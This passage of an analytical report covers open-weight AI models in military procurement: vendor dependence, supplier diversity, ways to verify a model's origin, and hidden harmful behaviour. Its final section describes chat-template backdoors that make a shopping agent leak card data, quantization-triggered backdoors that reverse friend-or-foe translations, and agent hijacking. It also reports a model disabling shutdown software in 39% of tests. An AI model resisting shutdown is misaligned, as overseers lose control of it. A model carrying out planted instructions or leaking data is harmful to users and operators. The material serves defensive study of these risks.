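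Most of the processors come from Nvidia, which has more than half of the market for data-center graphics chips. Nvidia has also agreed to buy Hugging Face, the site that hosts more than three million open models (The Indian Express, *Nvidia to buy Hugging Face for $12.9 billion*, 2026). Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, promised that developers would not need Nvidia hardware to use the site. Critics replied that Nvidia could still make models run fastest on its own chips. Model weights can still run on other companies' chips. Meta, for example, optimized its new model for Apple's processors, and two desktop Macs can run it.

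The people who run a system are harder to replace than the model weights. Grogan (2026) argues in *The End of the Foundation Model Era* that a government holding the weights doesn't depend on a vendor's policy, its finances or its staff's security clearances. This is largely right about policy and finances for a model the government already has. It is wrong about clearances, because someone with a clearance still has to install the model on a secret network, retune it and find out why it failed. Most of CamoGPT's small team were contractors. If a contractor's engineers are the only cleared people who understand a system, the Army depends on them regardless of the license terms.

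| Layer | What open weights change | What can still hold the buyer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Platform software | Other platforms can run the same model | Subscriptions, permissions and connections to other systems |
| Data and workflows | The prompts stay suited to the same model | Formats that other platforms can't read |
| Cloud | The buyer can move the model | A new authorization, and few secret-level providers |
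| Chips | Software for several kinds of chip can run the file | Speed on Nvidia's hardware, and servers already bought |
| Cleared staff | More engineers can learn the model in public | Only cleared people can work on the classified version |

In July 2026 Nvidia and other companies argued in a public letter that open weights reduce the risk of lock-in to a single provider. Business Standard's *Nvidia's $12.9 billion Hugging Face bet is about more than AI models* lists Microsoft, Dell and Palantir among the signatories. The claim is plausible, but these companies sell chips, clouds, servers and platforms, and free models increase demand for all four. A buyer can take their argument about models seriously and still ask for the same freedom to switch suppliers of those products.

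### Dependence on the next release

Nobody can take back a downloaded model, but it becomes outdated. Its knowledge stops at the date of its training data, and newer models outperform it. In time, the makers of serving engines and chips may stop testing their products with it. An army can delay this by retuning the model, but it will eventually want a better base model and can't compel anyone to publish one.

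Meta's record shows how uncertain that supply can be. Meta became known for its open Llama models and released the fourth generation in April 2025, but a year later it launched Muse Spark as a closed model. Fortune (2026) called Muse Spark even more proprietary than rivals' paid models because Meta offered outside developers only a private preview.

On August 10, 2026, Meta changed course again and released Muse Glimmer, a small family of open models for laptops. Nolan (2026) reports in *Meta embraces open-source AI models again* that Meta trained them on the outputs of its larger closed model, a method called distillation. The same day, Mark Zuckerberg published a 6,500-word essay arguing for American open models. Meta released the larger model's weights on October 15, according to CNA's *Meta releases open-weight Muse Spark model for coding, agentic tasks*. An Army team waiting for Meta's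 next general-purpose open models after Llama 4 would have waited 16 months for a laptop model and 18 months for a large one.

Meta still keeps its best models closed. ETV Bharat's *Meta Unveils New Open-Weight AI Model To Rival Chinese Competition* (2026) reports that three days before Meta released Muse Spark Open, it announced two closed models, Wonder and Wonder Full, and said they rivaled the best versions of ChatGPT and Claude. Nolan suggests that Meta returned to open weights partly to regain momentum after its models had fallen behind. If so, the policy could change again once Meta catches up.

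Other American developers now publish capable models, and they pay for them in different ways:

| Developer | Recent open-weight models | Main source of money |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Meta | Muse Glimmer (August 2026), Muse Spark Open (October 2026) | Advertising |
| Nvidia | Nemotron 3, with Nemotron 4 Super due in early 2027 | Chips |
| Reflection AI | Beam (October 2026) | Investors, including Nvidia |
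| OpenAI | gpt-oss (August 2025) | Closed models and investors |
| Google | Gemma 4 (2026) | Advertising and cloud services |
| Arcee | Trinity-Large-Thinking (2026) | Investors |

Nvidia has the clearest commercial reason to continue, because every open model in use needs processors. Infobae reports that Nvidia has committed more than $100 billion over five years to its own computing capacity, which it will "increasingly" use to train open models. On December 1, 2026, Nvidia announced the Nemotron 4 family, built with data and expertise from a coalition of partners. But Nvidia's business does better when customers buy bigger servers, so its incentive doesn't guarantee models that suit a soldier's laptop.

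OpenAI's incentive is weaker, since a very good open model would compete with the closed ones it sells. The Straits Times' *Nvidia-backed start-up Reflection unveils open AI model to rival China offerings* (2026) describes OpenAI's main focus as closed products. Arcee, a much smaller company, released a model with 399 billion weights under the permissive Apache 2.0 license. Reporting on the release, VentureBeat noted that Chinese companies had started moving back toward closed models, and asked who would produce the next open ones. That shift matters to the Pentagon even if it won't use Chinese models, because American companies cite competition from them as one of the main arguments for publishing open models of their own.

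Constantin (2026) reports in *Reflection's first open-weight model, Beam, aims at China's GLM-5.2* that Reflection's chief executive, Misha Laskin, presents openness as the only way for a customer to "own intelligence". A customer that has downloaded Beam does have lasting control over that model, but not over the team that would make the next version. Reflection depends on investors' money and rented computers. It has agreements worth billions of dollars for computing capacity with SpaceX and the cloud provider Nebius, and has discussed raising $2.5 billion. Its team may also soon work for another company. In October, Nvidia, which had already invested $800 million in Reflection, was in early talks to invest more or buy the company, according to Business Standard's *Nvidia in talks to deepen investment in or acquire AI startup Reflection*. One option was to hire the staff and license the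 technology without buying the firm.

### The Pentagon's eight suppliers and France's national one

The Pentagon is responding to uncertain supply by using many suppliers. On May 1, 2026, it announced agreements with eight companies to put their AI on classified networks: SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. Nvidia and Reflection are the open-model firms in the group. The War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* says the department aims to build an architecture that "prevents AI vendor lock". Emil Michael said the group would give the department "diversity of supply", according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026).

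The Pentagon could not immediately use everything it announced. Breaking Defense reported that some of the companies were still finalizing contracts. The department gave no prices or delivery dates, and Reflection had not yet released a model. In August, the forecaster FutureSearch put the median release date for Reflection's flagship at January 25, 2027. Reflection released Beam's weights on October 16, near the early end of the forecast range but five and a half months after the agreement. If Nvidia bought Reflection, both open-model suppliers would belong to the company that also makes most of the chips, so the eight companies on the list would provide fewer than eight independent sources.

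France relies much more on a single domestic developer. In January 2026 its armed forces ministry announced a framework agreement that gives the services and several defense research bodies access to Mistral's models and software, run on French-controlled infrastructure. The state investment bank, Bpifrance, holds a stake in the company. France therefore has a developer with strong reasons to consider the military's needs when it plans its next model, which the Army never had with Llama.

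It also concentrates the risk. If Mistral falls behind, France has no domestic rival of similar size and must choose between a weaker model and a foreign one. National backing doesn't guarantee openness either, since Mistral publishes the weights of some models and keeps others closed. When the weights are published, other French developers can do the kind of work CSIS has in mind, as racineai did when it continued training Mistral Small on military text. Mistral still trains its models on foreign chips from Nvidia, which is also one of its investors.

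Reflection took part in a US-brokered deal to build "sovereign AI" in South Korea, The Straits Times reports. South Korea would get models it can run itself but would depend on an American company for new ones. France, by contrast, accepts a narrower choice of models in return for more influence over where they come from.

### Would several closed suppliers do as well?

A buyer might get most of this freedom without open weights. Michael told Vincent that the Pentagon was wrong to rely on one model, even apart from the dispute with Anthropic, because that model might have fallen behind its competitors. He wanted several models because the leading model changes every month or even every week. If OpenAI raises its price or refuses a use, an office can switch to Gemini or Grok. The suppliers pay for training and upgrades, and the office gets better answers, at least according to the scores in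 *WARBENCH*.

This argument is strong for an office with a good connection and ordinary staff work. Competition between three closed suppliers probably does more to keep prices down than the right to download a model the office has no hardware to run. Open weights also wouldn't save the office much of the work of changing models.

Closed suppliers can leave a platform for reasons unrelated to the customer. OpenAI announced that it would stop offering its models on Cursor, a popular programming tool, from November 2026. SpaceX had bought Cursor's parent company, and OpenAI said it couldn't be sure that SpaceX would keep to its contract, according to The Indian Express. Cursor offered models from several developers, but its users still lost OpenAI's because of a dispute between OpenAI and SpaceX, both of which are on the Pentagon's list of eight. The Pentagon has far more influence than Cursor's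 users, but a military platform that changed owners could face the same problem.

Several closed suppliers can also fail together. A unit that loses its connection loses access to all their data-center models at once. The suppliers might adopt similar restrictions, or each might decide that an unprofitable classified version isn't worth updating. An open-weight model already on the military's own servers protects against all of these failures, provided its license allows the use.

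An open model may also be worth having even if it is rarely used. CSIS argues that open alternatives strengthen the government's position when it negotiates with closed suppliers, because a supplier can't demand more than the extra quality of its model is worth. This holds even if the open model is somewhat worse. But the supplier has to believe that the office would switch. For that, the office needs a server large enough to run the open model, an authorization to operate it and recent test results on its own workflows.

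## Can the origin of a downloaded model be established?

An office that keeps an open model in reserve needs to know whether its downloaded copy is exactly what the named developer released, which earlier models it descends from, and what data its developers trained it on. Answering one of these questions doesn't answer the others. An office can be certain that its copy of Llama 3.3 is Meta's file and still not know what text Meta trained the model on. An analyst can often show that a model descends from Llama without knowing who uploaded it or whether that person tampered with it.

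Closed models raise the same questions, but open ones usually have longer histories. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that open-weight models often go through many rounds of modification and redistribution, sometimes in several countries. Anyone involved can introduce a problem, and the more people there are, the harder it is to determine who did.

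### Checking the file

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short number. SHA-256, a common one, produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 letters and digits. The same file always gives the same hash. Changing one of Llama 3.3's 70 billion weights produces a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the original hash. An office can therefore check its copy by comparing 64 characters instead of 140 gigabytes. But someone who can replace a model on a website can usually also replace the hash posted beside it.

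A digital signature deals with most of this problem. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe a standard that works as follows:

1. The developer's software computes a hash of every file in the model's folder, including the weights, the configuration and the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens.
2. It lists the files and their hashes in a manifest.
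3. It computes a signature from the manifest with the developer's private key, a secret number.
4. The developer publishes the signature and manifest as a separate file, which leaves the model unchanged.
5. The buyer's software recomputes the hashes, compares them with the manifest, and checks the signature with the developer's public key.

Only someone with the private key can produce a signature that passes the check. The buyer still has to get the right public key, because if a fake website supplies both the model and the key, the model will pass. An office with an air-gapped network could bring in the developer's certificate once by a trusted route and use it to check every model that later arrives on a disk.

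Some publishers now sign their models. Nvidia has signed all of its own models in its catalog since March 2025, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. OpenSSF, the foundation behind the standard, describes a prototype for Google's Kaggle hub that signs models automatically during upload. Hugging Face, the largest hub, leaves more to its users, and its *Signing commits with GPG* explains how authors can set up keys to sign their changes. Without a signature, an author can put someone else's name on a change.

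Buyers have been slower to automate signature checks. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) reports that checking signatures on downloaded models is still manual. A tool that Red Hat ships checks a model before the software that uses it starts, but only if operators have labeled that software for checking. A military platform could go further and load only models with a valid signature from an approved developer.

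### What an AI bill of materials adds

A software bill of materials lists a program's components, so that users can tell whether a flaw found in one component affects them. An AI bill of materials does the same for a model. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) would have it list the architecture, the sources of the training data, the fine-tuning history, the software the model depends on, and any later modifications. For EdgeRunner-Camo, such a list would include the base model, which is missing from the company's announcement.

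Work on these documents so far consists mostly of formats, proposals and prototypes. In 2023 Young Bang, then a senior Army acquisition official, said the Army was considering asking vendors for such documents. *AIBoMGen* (2026) describes a prototype that writes the document automatically. An engineer submits a model, a dataset and the training settings, and the platform runs the training, then generates and signs the document. Someone who later receives the dataset or the model can check its hash against the signed document. This is more reliable than asking a vendor to fill in a form from memory, but it works only for training done on such a platform.

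The signature on a bill of materials only identifies who vouches for the list, so the list can still be false. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (2026) notes that developers rarely tie information about a model's origin to its files in a way that others can verify. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026) explains that this is hard to fix because no outsider can repeat the training and compare hashes, so an attacker who controls the training environment can produce valid documentation for a poisoned training run.

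### How a test of descent works

Hugging Face has a field for a model's parent, or base model, but authors can leave it empty and the site doesn't verify what they enter. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) reports that more than 60% of the models on the site name no parent. Analysts can often work out the parent from the weights instead.

*Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) presents a test with a known rate of false alarms. Its null hypothesis is that two models are independent, meaning that their training started from separate sets of random weights. The test relies on the positions of the units inside each layer. Llama 2 7B, for example, has 32 blocks with 11,008 hidden units each, and every unit has its own row of weights. These units have no natural order, so anyone can shuffle them, along with their connections, without changing the model's output.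 Similar units in two independently trained models would therefore be in the same positions only by chance. Fine-tuning adjusts each unit but leaves it in place, so a fine-tuned model's units should still line up with those of the original model.

The test has five steps:

1. Take one block and compare every unit in model A with every unit in model B, using the cosine similarity of their rows of weights. This is 1 if the rows are proportional and close to 0 if they are unrelated.
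2. Pair the units one to one so that the total similarity is as high as possible.
3. Measure how well the pairing preserves the original order, using Spearman's rank correlation, *r* = 1 − 6Σ*d*²/(*h*(*h*² − 1)). Here *h* is the number of units and *d* is the difference in position between the two units in a pair.
4. Convert *r* into a p-value, the probability of a correlation at least this high if the models are independent.
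5. Repeat this for every block and combine the p-values into one.

Suppose each model has five units. If B is a fine-tuned copy of A, unit 1 pairs with unit 1, unit 2 with unit 2 and so on. Every *d* is zero, so *r* is 1. If the models are independent, A's units 1 to 5 might pair with B's units 3, 5, 1, 4 and 2, in that order. The squared differences add up to 26, and *r* is 1 − 156/120 = −0.3. With only five units, a perfect match would occur by chance one time in 120. With 11,008 units, even a correlation of 0.05 would occur by chance less than one time in ten million.

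The analyst chooses the test's false-alarm rate. If a p-value below 0.01 counts as evidence that one model descends from another, the test will wrongly link 1% of pairs of independently trained models. This holds even if both developers used the same data, and even if one of them is dishonest, as long as the other used a standard training method that treats all units alike.

Zhu and colleagues tried the method on 21 models with the 7B Llama architecture, which form 210 pairs. It detected all 69 related pairs. That result is still consistent with a true miss rate of about 4%, or somewhat more because many of the pairs share a model. When they compared Llama 2 with four of its descendants, the p-values were below about 10⁻³⁰⁸, too small for the software to store. For four unrelated models, the p-values ranged from 0.16 to 0.60. One of those four was Meta's original Llama, so even a shared name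 and developer do not imply shared descent. A threshold of one in a billion would still catch all the descendants listed.

### What happens when someone changes the model

| Change | Result |
| --- | --- |
| Heavy fine-tuning | Zhu and colleagues still detected descent after 750 billion more tokens, 37.5% of Llama 2's original training |
| Shuffling the units | The basic test fails, but a second test by Zhu and colleagues works |
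| Pruning (removing layers or units) | The second test works; simpler comparisons of weights largely fail |
| Merging several models | Bin Adil and Aamir recovered one merge's published proportions to within 0.011 |
| Quantization to 4 bits | Bin Adil and Aamir measured a similarity of 0.998 to the parent and 0.003 to an unrelated model |
| Training on another model's outputs | Comparisons of weights can't detect it |

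The second test makes shuffling much less useful as a disguise. Each unit has two rows of weights, in separate matrices called "gate" and "up", which apparently have to move together or the model's output changes. The test runs text through both models, pairs their units once by gate values and once by up values, and checks whether the two pairings agree. Shuffling changes both pairings in the same way, so they still agree. The test has no mathematical guarantee on false alarms, but its results on 141 independent pairs behaved much like ordinary p-values. It also detected descent when the researchers retrained each of the 32 layers from scratch, one at a time.

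This test also identified which layers of Llama 3.1 8B Meta had probably kept when it pruned the model to make Llama 3.2 3B. Older methods handle pruning less well. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) compared Llama 2 7B with pruned descendants and found almost no direct similarity between their weights. The similarity also fell clearly for some fine-tuned models. An analyst who relied on that measure alone could wrongly conclude that a pruned model was new.

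In most merges, each weight is roughly a weighted average of the parents' weights, so an analyst can estimate each parent's share by fitting that average. For a merge with published shares of 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30, Bin Adil and Aamir estimated 0.371, 0.347 and 0.291. Their tool still labeled the result ambiguous, partly because two of the parents were very similar. The analyst also has to include the true parents among the candidates, or the fit will assign shares to more distant relatives.

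The tool, modelDNA, needs only 100 to 300 megabytes of a 7B model, not the full 15 gigabytes, and takes about two minutes. It found the right parent for all 13 models in its main test and gave no false alarms in 107 comparisons of unrelated models. But it returned "no match" for a model whose developer had expanded a 32-layer parent to 48 layers, because it can't yet compare models of different depths. A "no match" result therefore doesn't prove that a model is independent. When the test by Zhu and colleagues finds a relationship, it can't tell a parent from a sibling. *Who Built This Model?* (2026) tries to make such distinctions by comparing broader patterns in the weights.

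If the developer keeps the weights secret, outsiders can compare only outputs, which can mislead. Zhu and colleagues found that CodeLlama's outputs differed from Llama 2's more than those of two independently trained models did, even though CodeLlama descends from Llama 2.

### Products that did not name their base model

In March 2026 the company behind the programming tool Cursor launched a coding model called Composer 2. Users noticed references to Kimi, a family of open-weight models from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and pressed Cursor to explain. Cursor then confirmed that it had built Composer 2 on Kimi K2.5, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026). In a post that Willison (2026) reproduced, Moonshot congratulated Cursor and described the arrangement as an authorized commercial partnership. Cursor apparently had permission to use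 the model but had not told its customers.

Those customers found out what Composer was built on because someone happened to notice a name. A signature would not have helped them, because it could only have proved that Composer came from Cursor, which nobody doubted. They couldn't have tested the model's descent either, because Cursor offers it only through its own product.

A Cursor executive said that only about a quarter of the computing behind Composer 2 came from the base model. Cursor started its training from Kimi's weights, so this doesn't mean that only a quarter of the model is Chinese in origin. The figure implies about three times as much further training as Kimi had received, far beyond the 37.5% in the Llama 2 example. Some of this was reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding at practice tasks. It usually changes the weights less for the same amount of computing,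 so a test of descent might still work, but the published results don't guarantee it.

Cursor used the same base for Composer 2.5. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* lists Cursor's additional training data as undisclosed. Customers therefore know the base model but not what further data it was trained on. Whether further training by an American company makes such a model American depends on procurement rules and can't be determined from the weights.

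There have been other cases besides Cursor's. Bin Adil and Aamir recount that in 2024 the Llama3-V project turned out to have substantially copied MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5, a Chinese model itself built on Meta's Llama 3. In July 2025 an anonymous group published evidence that Huawei had derived its Pangu Pro model from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. The group measured how much the weights vary within each layer and found a correlation of 0.927 between the two models, compared with roughly 0.3 to 0.7 for unrelated pairs. Huawei denied the claim, and the group's analysis went offline. The correlation is suspicious, but it is weaker evidence than an exact p-value because how unusual it looks depends on which unrelated models the group chose for comparison.

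The test gave a clear answer for Miqu-70B, a leaked model from Mistral, which now supplies the French armed forces. Zhu and colleagues found that the model was not independent of Meta's Llama 2 70B. Other developers openly name the foreign models they build on. Zingg and colleagues list Bulgaria's BgGPT, whose developers built it for national sovereignty by further training Google's Gemma 2.

### The distillation accusations of September 2026

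A developer can also copy much of what a model does by training on its outputs, without copying any weights. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of doing this to American models. The agencies allege that the companies had extracted billions of tokens through millions of requests since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. To get around regional restrictions, the companies allegedly used resellers known as "transfer stations", which hid where requests came from.

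The agencies accept that distillation is a legitimate technique, which Meta used openly for Muse Glimmer. They object to the scale of the copying, the breaches of the American companies' terms of use, and the efforts to avoid detection.

Some details of the advisory are inconsistent. It says that between late 2024 and mid-2025 DeepSeek used GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and other models to train R1 and V3. But DeepSeek released R1 in early 2025, and those two American models didn't come out until August and September. DeepSeek could have used them for later versions of V3, but the advisory's dates would still be wrong. The list of models that Moonshot allegedly copied also includes gpt-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI gives away. These problems make the lists a poor substitute for a record of what went into a particular model, but they don't refute the main accusation, since the agencies may have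 evidence they can't publish.

A downloaded model's weights can't conclusively establish its origin. Zhu and colleagues define a distilled model as independent of its teacher because its training started from different random weights. In *Training Leaves Traces*, Thakur and Khoury (2026) report perfect separation, on small benchmark models, between true descendants and a group that included both independent and distilled models. That result is correct for a test of descent, but it means a distilled model passes as unrelated to its teacher.

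A model's outputs are only weak evidence of its origin. A model that names OpenAI as its creator may have been trained on ChatGPT's answers or, like TRACLM, on general training pairs that contained the claim. The American companies can find evidence more easily because they can see the requests sent to their models. According to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026), the warning signs include constant use and new subscriptions that quickly reach their limits.

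The agencies recommend that American companies subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers, including by limiting the depth of the reasoning. If this works, people who download a distilled model will get one made worse by those answers, and the flaws may carry over to anything they build on it. The agencies allege that Moonshot used GPT-4o data to train Kimi K2, the predecessor of K2.5. If so, Composer may have inherited traits from an American model through a Chinese one, and comparing its weights with GPT-4o's would not reveal the connection.

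### A quantized copy from an unknown uploader

Suppose an office wants a 4-bit model for a laptop and finds one from an uploader it doesn't know. The developer signed only the full-size original, and quantization changes the file, so the hashes no longer match. The uploader could sign the smaller copy, but that would show only who published it. Liu and Tsai (2026) point out in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* that someone who had tampered with the model could sign it just as easily.

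The obvious way to check a quantized model's origin is to quantize the original again and compare the results. Liu and Tsai examined 198 of the most downloaded repositories of models in GGUF, a popular format for quantized models. None recorded everything needed for an exact reproduction, though 148 lacked only a record of the software environment that produced the file. The format has no field for this information, so the absence of complete records is not evidence of tampering.

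Liu and Tsai then tried to reproduce eight files from four repositories with unusually good documentation. Using only the published information, they matched one file. After they supplied two undisclosed settings, seven matched on x86 processors, the kind in most servers. One setting determines how many bits each part of the model gets. The other determines whether the software combines a multiplication and an addition into one step, which rounds the result once instead of twice. The difference in rounding can change the scale the software chooses for a group of weights, and therefore the stored values.

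A legitimate copy can therefore fail the comparison. In experiments on a model with 1.5 billion weights, random tampering with up to about 0.2% of them, or 3 million weights, could be indistinguishable from the differences that legitimate software settings produced. The statistical check missed a targeted change altogether. A test of descent can identify the parent model of a 4-bit file, but rounding errors at that precision look much like light fine-tuning, so the test could miss slight retraining by the uploader.

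The office can avoid most of this by downloading the signed original and quantizing it itself. The usual software runs on an ordinary processor, and the office then knows every setting. It should still test the result, because a developer could design a model to misbehave only after quantization or plant hidden behavior in other ways.

### What developers disclose about training data

In October 2026 Zingg and colleagues listed Llama 4, Gemma 4, DeepSeek V4 and Mistral Large 3 among the open-weight models released without their training data. Their list of fully open models includes OLMo, Switzerland's Apertus 1.5 and Nvidia's Nemotron 3, although Nvidia withholds some data that it has no right to redistribute. At least one of the Pentagon's eight suppliers for classified networks, Nvidia, therefore offers models whose training data is mostly open to inspection.

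Published training data lets an analyst answer specific questions. If Llama 3's training data had been published, Ruiz and Sell could have checked whether it included the online study cards that some of their Army exam questions came from. Published data is less useful for searching for anything dangerous, because there is too much of it to examine closely. Some developers publish only lists of web addresses, and the pages may change or disappear. Developers also use other models to write some of the training text, so even a fully open model may have been trained on the outputs of a closed one.

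An outsider also cannot confirm that the published data produced the published weights, though Zingg and colleagues describe several attempts to make this possible. One is "attested training", in which parts of the process run inside protected hardware that signs a record of what happened. So far this works only for small models and for fine-tuning, and the user has to trust the hardware's maker. The Army could still use it to obtain a reliable record of its own fine-tuning, even if the history of the base model remained unclear.

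Publishing training data also creates security risks. An attacker can search the data for languages that are rare in the safety training, because harmful requests in those languages are more likely to succeed. Someone who knows how the developer filters its data can write poisoned documents that pass the filter, and if the dataset is a list of web addresses, an attacker may be able to change the pages it links to. Open data can also expose personal information and make it easier for copyright holders to sue. Zingg and colleagues warn that a government's use of a model could attract more scrutiny and lawsuits, and that users might then lose access to the model.

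They conclude that no level of openness is best for everyone. But for a military that has already chosen open weights, most of the added risk comes from the weights, because an attacker can use them to study the model and practice against it. Publishing the data as well probably adds less risk, and it gives the buyer evidence about the model's origin that neither a signature nor a test of descent can provide.

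## Can a downloaded model hide harmful behavior from its testers?

An office can know who made a model, and from what data, without knowing how it will behave in every situation. Much bad behavior is accidental. A jailbreak, for example, is a prompt that gets a model to answer a request its developer trained it to refuse. In agent hijacking, someone hides instructions in an email or document, and an agent that reads them carries them out. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government testing body, describes hijacking as a growing risk for any agent that processes outside data. A backdoor differs from both because someone put it in the model on purpose, and perhaps only that person knows what triggers it.

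Testers can't always tell a planted backdoor from a flaw the model learned by accident. IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, ran a multi-year program called TrojAI to find planted behavior in AI models. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes "natural" trojans, which models develop by learning false shortcuts, such as always associating cows with grass. An attacker who discovers such a shortcut may be able to exploit it much like a backdoor, although nobody planted it.

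### Files, packages and templates

A downloaded model can cause harm through code that runs when software loads the file, through the packages around the model, through the chat template or through the weights. Testing the model's answers is a poor way to check the first two. Some file formats can carry code that runs as soon as someone opens the file, before the model answers anything. Formats that hold only numbers and labels, such as safetensors, avoid this problem. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Natanzi and Tang, 2026) also recommends loading models in a sandbox, an environment closed off from the rest of the system.

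The packages that run models can also have flaws. In 2024 researchers reported that a malicious model file could run an attacker's code through llama-cpp-python, a package for running models on ordinary computers. The same year, an engineer who noticed that logins had become slightly slow discovered a deliberate backdoor in xz Utils, a compression tool found on most Linux systems. Someone had spent about two years winning the trust of the project's developers before adding the backdoor, which could give outsiders access to servers. The attack had nothing to do with AI, but many model servers run on Linux and depend on hundreds of such packages.

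A model's chat template, the small file that formats a conversation for it, is a program that runs with every request. Fogel, Hofman and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, altered the templates of 18 open-weight models from seven families without changing the weights. They then asked factual questions with and without a trigger phrase. Without the phrase, the models answered about 90% of the questions correctly, as they had with their original templates, but adding it reduced accuracy to 15% on average. The wrong answers were fluent and plausible. Asked what career Nikola Tesla's father had planned for him, one model answered medicine instead of the priesthood.

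The effect on agents was more serious. In four trials with the trigger, the altered template made a shopping agent send the buyer's full card details to an outside server every time, and the purchase still went through. In three trials without the trigger, the agent sent nothing. On a standard set of agent tasks, the attack succeeded 61% of the time with one Mistral model and 69% with gpt-oss-20b, but only 19% with Qwen3-8B. Fogel and colleagues attribute the lower figure to interference from Qwen's long reasoning, not to better safety.

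The usual defenses did little to stop the attack. Hugging Face's automated scans did not flag the altered files, and filters that check the user's input missed the harmful text because it came from the template. One defense cut the attack's success rate on another set of tasks from 83% to 36%, but it also left the agent unable to do any of its legitimate work.

A template is at least short enough to read. Fogel and colleagues counted more than 1.8 million quantized GGUF files on Hugging Face but only 3,130 distinct templates among them, so a government office could review every template it might use. It could also replace a file's template with the developer's own, which a signature on the original release would cover.

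### A model that changed when compressed

The weights are much harder to inspect, and a military usually changes them before use by quantizing the model to fit its hardware. Dardini, Stanzione and colleagues (2026) tested the risks of this step in *Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models*. They prepared tampered versions of two Meta translation models and had them translate 1,000 made-up military radio messages from English into Ukrainian. The table gives the share of friend-or-foe terms that each model reversed, for instance by calling an enemy an ally.

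| Model | 16-bit weights | 8-bit | 4-bit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NLLB-200 (1.3 billion weights) | 0% | 56% | 82% |
| M2M100 (1.2 billion weights) | 0% | 83% | 85% |

An office that tested only the full-precision models would have found no reversals. An ordinary quality score might not have revealed them after quantization either. At 4 bits, M2M100 reversed 85% of the most important terms, but its overall translation score fell only from 33.4 to 31.3 out of 100. The score measures how many words and phrases match a reference translation, and swapping "hostile" for "friendly" changes only one word.

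Dardini and colleagues also tampered with two small chat models, one from Meta and one from Google. After quantization, the models' summaries of political news shifted to the right by 0.22 to 0.33 on a 0-to-1 scale, as scored by an automated classifier. An analyst would find this shift harder to notice than a reversed label, because every sentence in a slanted summary can be true.

This kind of backdoor needs no trigger phrase, so the behavior appears all the time once the model is quantized, which helps the tester. Even in the mildest translation case, with 56% of terms reversed, the chance that five independent terms would all come out right is 0.44⁵, or less than 2%. Testing the exact files that users would run would have exposed the behavior in every experiment in the study, but the tester has to check the friend-or-foe terms as well as the overall quality.

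Switching to a different quantization method helped less reliably. When Dardini and colleagues prepared NLLB-200 for one 8-bit method, the model reversed 84% of terms under that method, 46% under one 4-bit method and 5% under the other two. M2M100's reversal rate dropped from 86% to about 5% or 6% under all three 4-bit methods. An outsider who doesn't know which method an army uses may therefore fail, but an insider at a contractor would probably know.

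The study is good evidence that such a backdoor is possible, but weak evidence of how likely one is in practice. All four models had about a billion weights, roughly a seventieth the size of the Llama model in CamoGPT. The messages came from templates, which may have made the tampering easier, and each experiment ran only once. The tampering also lowered the quality of the full-precision translation models by 5 to 6 points, which a strict acceptance test might have caught.

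### What a clean test result rules out

Backdoors with a rare trigger are a harder problem for testers. Suppose a model fails on a fraction *p* of questions. The chance that it passes *N* random tests in a row is (1 − *p*)^*N*. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives approximately

*p* = 3/*N*.

If a model passes 3,000 tests without a failure, the tester can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 0.1%. A platform with 4,000 daily users who each ask ten questions could still give up to 40 bad answers a day.

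The bound also applies only to questions like those in the test. Suppose a trigger phrase appears in one ordinary question in a million. The 3,000 tests would have a 0.3% chance of including it, and the tester would need about three million tests for a 95% chance. On the same platform, users would type the phrase about once every 25 days. If the phrase never occurs in ordinary work, no random sample of ordinary questions, however large, will include it. An attacker could still get it to the model in a document that the platform retrieves.

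Testers can't feasibly try every possible phrase either. Llama 3 models have a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, which allows roughly 2 × 10¹⁵ sequences of just three tokens. Testing them all at a thousand per second would take more than 60,000 years.

Experiments with known backdoors support this. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a model with a backdoor triggered by a prompt expressing obsession with a fictional franchise, such as Harry Potter. The researchers had the model generate 512 texts without a prompt, hoping that the output would include memorized information about the trigger. Only one text was related to the backdoor, and that text would not have triggered it.

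Repeated prompting works somewhat better. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) compared two ways of testing six fine-tuned models from the outside. Sending the same prompt repeatedly found a trigger in 0.83% of rounds, and feeding each answer back in as the next prompt found one in 2.16%. At the higher rate, a tester would need about 140 rounds for a 95% chance of finding a trigger, which is a practical number to run. But the 2.16% rate is an average over backdoors the researchers planted themselves, and results varied by model. In the Qwen 3 model, feeding back the answers found the trigger in 7% of rounds, while repeating the same prompt never found it.

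A model can also behave differently under test even if nobody has planted hidden behavior in it. In October 2026 the Chinese safety group Fangcun AI ran 34 evaluations of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash as an agent. After a warning that shutdown was imminent, the model disabled the shutdown software in 39% of tests, but in only 2% when its instructions told it to allow shutdown. Fangcun cautioned that the model often appeared to recognize that it was being evaluated, according to Geo News' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026). If so, the 39% rate may not reflect how the model would behave in normal use.

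### Searching the weights

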